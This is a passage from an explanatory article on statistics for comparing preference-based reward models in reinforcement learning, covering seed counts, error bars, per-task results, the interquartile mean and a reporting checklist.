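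If the test set has a fixed number of trajectories from each generator or noise level, each resample should keep those numbers. Researchers can compare two reward models by scoring both on every resample and reporting the interval for the difference, which cancels much of the variation due to the choice of trajectories. These intervals describe only the trained models tested, so estimating uncertainty about the method that produced them still requires several training runs.

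### What three, five or ten seeds can detect

Recent studies use between three and a hundred runs. The last two columns of the table below show the smallest difference between two methods that a 5% significance test would detect 80% of the time, assuming unpaired seeds and normally distributed results. The final column assumes a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, which is typical of the success rates that Taranovic and colleagues report for one version of their method with 50 labelled pairs.

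| Study | Runs | Spread reported | Detectable difference, in standard deviations | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tien and colleagues | 3 | None in the main tables | 3.1 | 34 |
| Nie and colleagues | 5 | 1.96 standard errors | 2.0 | 22 |
| *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* | 5 | Standard deviation, or none | 2.0 | 22 |
| Taranovic and colleagues | 10 | 2 standard errors | 1.3 | 15 |
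| Kaufmann and colleagues, simulated choices | 100 | 95% interval | 0.4 | 4 |

Tien and colleagues used three seeds, which were enough for their main finding because success rates with the learned and true rewards differed by 73 points on Reacher and 96 on Itch Scratching. Three seeds were too few to show that more preference data helped on Reacher, where success rose by only 6 points, or to tell whether bad luck caused the poor HalfCheetah policy from the most accurate reward model. Metcalf and colleagues used ten seeds for their walker tasks, which is still too few to detect differences of a few points unless the results vary little.

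Kaufmann and colleagues could do 100 runs because these experiments trained small networks on artificial choices and involved no policy. Their method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. An advantage of that size would probably be hard to establish with five runs of a robot task.

Error bars also need a label that says what they show. With ten seeds and a standard deviation of 11 points, a paper could print ±11 (one standard deviation), ±3.5 (one standard error) or ±7 (two standard errors) for the same results. The usual multiplier for a 95% interval, 1.96, assumes that the standard deviation is known. When researchers estimate it from five runs, an interval of ±1.96 standard errors contains the true mean only about 88% of the time, and from three runs about 81%. The correct multipliers are 2.78 for five runs and 4.30 for three.

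The bands in Nie and colleagues' plots are also narrow because the five runs use different environment seeds but only one trained network for each version of the reward model, so the bands leave out variation from retraining it. Within each task, policy training starts from the same weights for every version, which makes the comparison fairer. If those weights were also the same in all five runs, the bands leave out their effect too.

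Choosing which score to report can add a bias that more seeds don't remove. Taranovic and colleagues smooth each run's results over eight neighbouring evaluation points and report the peak. Picking the best of several noisy scores raises every method's result, especially for unstable methods. Choosing the evaluation point in advance avoids this bias.

### Averages over tasks

A reward model can have a high mean accuracy across tasks and still fail on one of them. If a model scores 0.95 on nine tasks and 0.50 on the tenth, its mean is 0.905, the same as that of a model that scores 0.905 on all ten. An accuracy of 0.50 is no better than guessing, so a policy trained with the first model on the tenth task would probably learn nothing useful.

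With 50 labelled pairs, Taranovic and colleagues' method had an average success rate of 51.6% over ten Meta-World tasks, and behaviour cloning, which imitates recorded actions, averaged 46.2%.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | PAWS (Transformer version) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window Close | 69 | 94 | +25 |
| Door Open | 48 | 70 | +22 |
| Faucet Close | 51 | 67 | +16 |
| Button Press | 69 | 80 | +11 |
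| Sweep Into | 30 | 35 | +5 |
| Plate Slide | 47 | 48 | +1 |
| Push Back | 25 | 26 | +1 |
| Lever Pull | 36 | 28 | −8 |
| Peg Insert Side | 33 | 24 | −9 |
| Drawer Open | 54 | 44 | −10 |

Most of the gain comes from four tasks, and the method did worse than plain imitation on three. With 500 preference pairs, it beat imitation on all ten tasks.

The average gain of 5.4 points is probably real on these ten tasks, since the published spreads imply a margin of error of about 3 points if the runs are independent. The gain may not hold on other tasks of the same kind, because it varies widely between tasks. The ten differences have a standard deviation of 12.8, which gives a 95% interval from about −4 to 15 for the average gain across such tasks. Testing more tasks would narrow that interval, while running more seeds would hardly change it.

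Readers can also use per-task results to check broad claims. Taranovic and colleagues state that both versions of their method beat every baseline on all four locomotion tasks with either number of pairs, but their table has exceptions. With 50 pairs on HalfCheetah, the simpler version scored 810 and behaviour cloning scored 1,019. The simpler version still had the higher average over the four tasks, at 566 against 547.

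Averaging raw returns across tasks gives the most weight to the tasks with the largest returns. Normalised scores avoid this by setting a random policy's return to 0 and a reference policy's return to 1 on every task. The reference policy is often trained on the true reward. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5 on every task, but noisy labels make the highest achievable accuracy differ between tasks. An accuracy of 0.70 is four-fifths of the way from guessing to a maximum of 0.75, but only two-fifths of the way to a maximum of 1.

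Normalised scores can become extreme when the random and reference policies have similar scores. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues therefore recommend the interquartile mean in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). It pools the runs from all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Suppose a method's two runs on each of four tasks score 0.02 and 0.05, 0.6 and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and 3.3 and 3.5. The ordinary mean is 1.23, which suggests that the method is better than the reference, although it was better on only one task. The interquartile mean is 0.75.

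That figure describes the middle of the results much better, but it discards both runs of the task on which the method failed. Agarwal and colleagues recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each score, which would show the failure. They also compute confidence intervals by resampling the runs within each task, so every task stays in the calculation.

Tasks with few test pairs need their own intervals. If one task has 1,000 pairs with an accuracy of 0.95 and another has ten pairs with an accuracy of 0.5, pooling all the pairs gives 0.946, which barely reflects the second task. Averaging the two accuracies gives 0.725, but then each of the ten pairs moves the result by 5 points. An interval shows how uncertain the small task's accuracy is, which neither average does. Nie and colleagues' interval for a task with ten pairs, for example, runs from 20% to 100%.

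Resampling breaks down when a model makes no errors on a task's small test set. If the model ranks all ten pairs correctly, every resample also gives 1.0, so the interval has no width. Yet even if the ten pairs are independent, a model with a true accuracy of 0.74 would get a perfect score one time in 20. The only good remedy is to collect more trajectories for that task.

### A checklist for comparing preference-generation methods

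- Give the number of test trajectories, and of policies that produced them, next to the number of pairs. Resample trajectories to get the interval.
- State what each seed changed and what stayed fixed, including the expert or demonstrations behind the data.
- Generate several fresh datasets with each method. Keep the label budget, the network and the common test set the same for all methods.
- Publish the result of every run, and give intervals for the differences between methods on matched seeds.
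- Say whether error bars show standard deviations, standard errors or confidence intervals, and use a multiplier that suits the number of runs.
- Report accuracy and policy performance for each task, with intervals, before any average. Point out the worst task.
- Choose the evaluation point before training, and avoid reporting each run's peak.
- If people supply the labels, train more than one run on each person's labels.
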